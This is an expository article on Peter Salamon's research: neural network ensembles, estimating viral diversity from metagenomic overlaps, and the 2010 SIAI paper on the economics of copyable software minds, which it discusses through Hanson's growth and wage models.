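Training a neural network is also a search with many local minima. A program adjusts the network's weights, which set the strength of its connections, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Networks that start from different random weights usually reach different solutions and make partly different mistakes.

In *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990), Hansen and Salamon proposed two ways to improve neural networks that sort inputs into classes. The first is cross-validation, which tests networks on examples held back from training and uses the results to choose their size and settings. The second is to train several similar networks and combine their outputs. They showed that such an ensemble can reduce the error that remains after cross-validation.

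The arithmetic of a majority vote explains why. Suppose three networks each give the wrong answer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, or if all three are, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. The total is 10.4%. With five networks it falls to 5.8%. Voting helps only if the networks are right more often than not. If each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

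Independence is a strong assumption, since networks trained on the same examples tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If every network misclassifies the same 10% of inputs, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest, each network still has an error rate of 20%, but voting reduces errors much less than it would if all errors were independent.

| Networks | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, 10% of inputs fool all |
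|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

However many networks are added, the error rate in the last column cannot fall below 10%.

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, by Krogh and Vedelsby, gives an exact relation between disagreement and error for networks that predict a number. The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the "ambiguity", which is the spread of the members' outputs. If the true value is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, with an average of 10. Their mean prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1, so the ambiguity is 9. A researcher can measure the ambiguity without knowing the right answers.

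Later papers often trace neural network ensembles to Hansen and Salamon, and some accounts credit Salamon with introducing the idea. The credit is fair if shared with Hansen and limited to ensembles of trained neural networks as a research subject. Combining votes is much older. The Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority decisions mathematically in 1785, and Nils Nilsson's 1965 book *Learning Machines* described committees of simple threshold units that decide by majority. Software engineers had also proposed guarding against faults by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a vote.

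Ensembles are now a standard tool in machine learning. In bagging, each member trains on a different random sample of the data. In boosting, each new member gives extra weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong. Many systems for classifying tabular data combine hundreds of decision trees in one of these ways. Developers also run one language model several times on the same question and take the most common answer.

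Salamon returned to neural networks in his work with biologists. The csauthors.net bibliography *Peter Salamon* includes a 2012 paper on networks trained to detect viral structural proteins. It also includes a 2020 paper on PhANNs, a web tool that classifies such proteins in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

### Estimating viral diversity from overlaps

Salamon had studied phages since the early 2000s, when biologists at San Diego State wanted to know how many kinds of virus live in the sea. Viruses grow only in a host, and biologists could not culture most marine hosts. Viruses also lack a common gene that could be used to tell them apart. Breitbart, Salamon and colleagues (2002), in *Genomic analysis of uncultured marine viral communities*, avoided both problems by sequencing random pieces of DNA from a whole community at once, an approach called metagenomics. *Viral Metagenomics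 as a Tool to Track Sources of Fecal Contamination* calls this the first published use of viral metagenomics.

The team filtered 200 litres of surface seawater from each of two sites, Scripps Pier in La Jolla and Mission Bay in San Diego. They broke the viral DNA into random fragments and sequenced 1,061 from the pier and 873 from the bay. Over 65% of the sequences had no significant match in the GenBank database.

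The team estimated how many types were present by looking for fragments that overlapped. The fewer types a community has, the more of its fragments will come from the same genome and overlap. The team counted two fragments as overlapping if they shared at least 20 letters of DNA with a 98% match. They had tested this threshold by cutting up known phage genomes and reassembling them, and it could separate even the close relatives T3 and T7.

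For n fragments from a genome of length L, the probability that one fragment overlaps the next is

p = 1 − exp(−nx/L)

where x is the fragment length minus the minimum overlap. The team took every genome to be 50,000 letters long and every fragment to be 663, so x was 643. With 20 fragments from one genome, p is about 23%. The model adds up the expected overlaps over all the types in the community, and the team adjusted the number of types and their abundances until the result matched the data.

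The pier sample had 17 pairs of overlapping fragments and two groups of three, or 21 overlaps. By this formula, a community of about 690 equally common types would also give 21 overlaps, but only about 0.4 groups of three. The extra groups suggest that some types are much more common than others. The team therefore used a power law, in which the abundance of the *i*th most common type is proportional to 1/i^b. The power law fitted both samples better than an exponential decline, with the most common virus making up 2–3% of each community.

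In *Metagenomic Analyses of an Uncultured Viral Community from Human Feces* (2003), Breitbart, Hewson and colleagues, again including Salamon, applied the method to about 500 grams of faeces from one healthy 33-year-old man. They found no significant match for 59% of the 532 sequences and estimated that there were about 1,200 viral types, with the most common making up about 4% of the total.

In *PHACCS, an online tool for estimating the structure and diversity* (2005), Angly, Rodriguez-Brito and colleagues turned the method into public software with Salamon's help and reanalysed the same samples.

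| Sample | Pairs, threes and fours | First estimate of types | 2005 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripps Pier | 17, 2, 0 | 3,318 ± 2,116 | 3,350 |
| Mission Bay | 13, 2, 0 | 7,114 ± 8,691 | 7,180 |
| Human faeces | 18, 2, 2 | 1,250 ± 230 | 2,390 |

These numbers are very uncertain. For Mission Bay, the margin of error is larger than the estimate. The faeces estimate initially ranged from 1,250 to 1,930, depending on the assumed genome length, and then nearly doubled on reanalysis. Chao1, a standard estimator that assumes no particular pattern of abundances, gave only 162 types for the same sample.

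The choice of the power law matters even more. For the pier sample, a lognormal distribution fits almost as well but gives about four times as many types. By the PHACCS measure, the power law is only about 9% more likely to produce the observed overlaps. A couple of dozen overlaps can show that a community is diverse and uneven, but they provide little information about its rarest types, which make up most of the total count. Angly and colleagues call their results approximations and note that the method treats all genomes as equally long and that the samples left out RNA viruses and larger DNA viruses.

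The main finding, that most viral diversity was unknown, held up in larger studies. *The Marine Viromes of Four Oceanic Regions* (Angly, Felts and colleagues, 2006) extended the work to 184 samples from 68 sites. According to *Environmental bacteriophages*, the results pointed to several hundred thousand viral species worldwide. By 2019 researchers could assemble large catalogues from the sequences. *Metagenomic Analysis of the Diversity of DNA Viruses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identified 29,967 viral populations in ten samples from the South China Sea and the nearby Pacific. Salamon and Steve Rayhawk were both co-authors of the 2006 survey, and four years later they were co-authors again on a paper about the economics of software minds.

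## The 2010 paper on the economics of software minds

Steven Kaas, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Peter Salamon wrote *Economic Implications of Software Minds*. MIRI lists it in the proceedings of the 2010 European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in Munich that October. SIAI also issued a version dated 10 August.

The paper began as "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth", one of several proposals SIAI put to donors in a fundraising drive that ran until the end of February 2010. Donors could earmark gifts for particular proposals, but most were not interested, and only two papers received earmarked gifts. In economists' models of "endogenous growth", technology improves as a result of economic activity, such as experience in production, instead of at a rate set from outside. Work on the paper continued after the conference, but it had not become a journal article by 2011.

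### SIAI and the Munich conference

SIAI worried that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals harmful to them, and hoped eventually to build a "friendly" one. It told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) in an interview that it was still laying the basic groundwork, and that the project itself could cost several million dollars a year. Academic papers were part of the groundwork. At the end of 2010 Kaj Sotala, who had been a visiting fellow there from April to July, wrote that SIAI was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery into gear".

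Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, organised a track on the technological singularity at the Munich conference. The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines design ever more intelligent machines or progress becomes too fast to predict. Carl Shulman shared Eden's invitation with readers of the LessWrong forum in *Singularity call for papers*. He thought good papers could "help to legitimate and cultivate the field" and poor ones could do the reverse. He added that SIAI might pay some authors' travel costs.

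One reader objected that the call left out economics and politics. The reply was that the track had to keep to themes suited to a conference on computing and philosophy. Eden (2010) still asked the conference what evidence from economic theories or the history of technology pointed to a singularity by 2050. He also asked what exactly the hypothesis claimed and whether anything could refute it.

MIRI lists five of its papers in the proceedings. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, discussed a common argument for human-level AI before 2060, which is that hardware more powerful than the brain will be cheap within several decades and the software will probably follow within two more. Anna Salamon, Rayhawk and János Kramár asked whether a compact theory could capture general intelligence or whether intelligence is a collection of special tricks, which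 might make it slow to improve. Joshua Fox and Shulman argued the thesis in their title, *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*. Sotala wrote the fifth paper.

### A worker who can be copied

A software mind is a mind that runs as a program. It could be an AI that people designed or an upload, which is a detailed emulation of a particular human brain. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calls both kinds digital minds. He mentions the 2010 paper in one sentence, alongside work by the economist Robin Hanson, as a general look at the economic effects of digital minds that can be copied. The sentence doesn't describe the paper's model or conclusions.

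Copying matters because people are slow and expensive to produce. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and many jobs need years of training after that. The owner of a trained software mind could copy it at once for the price of the hardware to run it. The owner could also save a copy while it was rested and motivated, and go back to it whenever the working copy tired.

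Hanson had argued since 1994 that such copying would push wages down. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, somebody profits by making another. Each new copy competes with the rest, so pay falls until it just covers the hardware. Sotala points out that the copies, though individually poor, would together control a great deal of wealth if they could co-operate.

### Hanson's growth model

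Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal version of the argument on a mailing list. It is a useful guide to the question, though Kaas and co-authors may have answered it differently. The full paper, by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for what an economy can produce:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents set how much each input matters. Because the inputs are multiplied together, adding computers makes each worker more valuable, so machines complement people. Hanson then lets L be the sum of human workers and machine intelligences, so a machine intelligence can also replace a person completely.

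The wage is what one more worker adds to output, αY/L. The rent on a computer has to cover interest on its price and the loss in its value as newer ones get cheaper. As long as renting a machine intelligence costs more than hiring a person, nobody builds one, and wages rise with output per person. When the rent drops to the wage, investors build as many machines as are profitable. From then on the wage equals the rent and falls with the price of computers.

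Suppose a machine that does a job exactly as well as a person costs $80 an hour to run, and the cost halves every two years. Someone who earns $30 an hour costs less than the machine for almost three years, and may get a rise in that time as other computers make the work more valuable. After ten years the machine costs $2.50 an hour, and no employer would pay a person more than that for the same work.

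If computer prices halve every two years and the other parameters take values Hanson considers conservative, output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and 45% a year after it, cutting the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Growth speeds up because labour, which previously grew only as fast as the human population, can now be manufactured with a technology that improves much faster than most.

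These figures assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. Hanson also tried an endogenous version, in which technology improves with experience, and the results were far more extreme. Human labour starts with an exponent of 0.25. Shifting only 0.009 of that to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Shifting 0.01 leaves no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. A model this sensitive to small changes can't give a usable forecast, but it does show why the assumption about technology matters so much.

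Hanson mentioned a separate projection, based on long-run growth trends, that world output would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He considered the projection highly uncertain, and the change has not happened. At the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double.

People who kept a constant share of the world's capital, including the machines or the debts that machines owed, could have rapidly rising incomes even as wages fell and their labour became almost worthless. Someone with no capital would have only the wage, which in the model can fall below what a person needs to live on.

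### Where wages could hold up

The predicted permanent fall in wages depends heavily on machines being perfect substitutes for human labour. Hanson considered services that only a human can provide, perhaps because customers value being served by a real person. If a fairly small amount of such work keeps human labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of letting it fall to zero, output still doubles every 27 months, and wages rise with it. By Hanson's formulas, a sudden drop in the exponent from 0.25 to 0.05 would cut wages by four fifths, but growth would make up the loss in about five and a half years.

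A more realistic version of the model ranks jobs by how far people outperform computers at them. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and move up the ranking as they get cheaper. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. Computer prices again halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of the job types to three quarters in four years. The formulas imply that human wages fall by about a quarter over those four years, while output per person more than doubles.

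Wages then depend on the jobs at the top of the ranking. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If there are always jobs at which people are better by a large enough margin, wages can go on rising. We can't tell from economic theory which case holds, because that depends on what machines will be able to do.

Hanson assumes that machine intelligences can be produced and put to work instantly, but real computers need factories and electricity. If these can't keep up with demand, buyers will bid up the rent on computing power. The ceiling on wages is then the price that computing power would fetch in its next best use. If an hour of it costs $2.50 to supply but other firms will pay $40, an employer saves nothing by using it to replace a worker who earns $30 an hour.

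How long a shortage lasted would depend partly on whether hardware or software came first, which connects this question to Shulman and Sandberg's. Sotala describes a "hardware overhang", in which computers powerful enough to run digital minds are common well before anyone can write the software. Owners could then run many copies as soon as the software existed, leaving wages little time to adjust. If the software came first, the early copies would be scarce and expensive. Estimates of the hardware needed are very imprecise. One that Sotala cites for uploads ranges from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and it predicts that a million dollars would first buy that much computing power sometime between 2019 and 2044.

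Hanson's argument also depends on competition. *Economic consequences of AGI*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, describes it alongside forecasts of growth so sudden that a single agent or a small group takes control. Wages would then depend on what that agent or group wanted.

Economists now study these questions much more than they did in 2010. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, compares models in which AI automates production with models in which it also automates research. Automating production typically speeds growth and reduces labour's share of income, and automating research as well speeds growth further. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work. Growth then follows the growth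 of computing power, and wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. This is close to Hanson's ceiling, except that the price of computing power reflects the scarcity of hardware. Labour's share of income approaches zero, as it does in Hanson's model when no work is reserved for people.

### Peter Salamon's part in it

The paper lists its four authors alphabetically, so Peter Salamon's place at the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed, and the publication record doesn't show which parts were his. He had worked with Rayhawk before, on marine viruses, and a mathematician would have been useful for a paper on growth.

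His co-authors were more involved with the institute. In the same year, Kaas, Rayhawk and Anna Salamon co-wrote SIAI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with four others, and Rayhawk and Anna Salamon had also co-written a paper on forecasting AI for the 2009 conference. Peter Salamon co-wrote neither, and MIRI's list, which runs from 2001 to 2025, has no other entry under his name.

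Salamon's authorship is good evidence that he thought the economics of software minds was worth a paper. It is much weaker evidence about whether or when he expected such minds to exist, or whether he shared SIAI's fears about them. A mathematician can work out the consequences of a cheap, copyable worker without believing that one is coming. His absence from the paper on catastrophic risks doesn't show that he disagreed with it either, since he may not have been asked to contribute.
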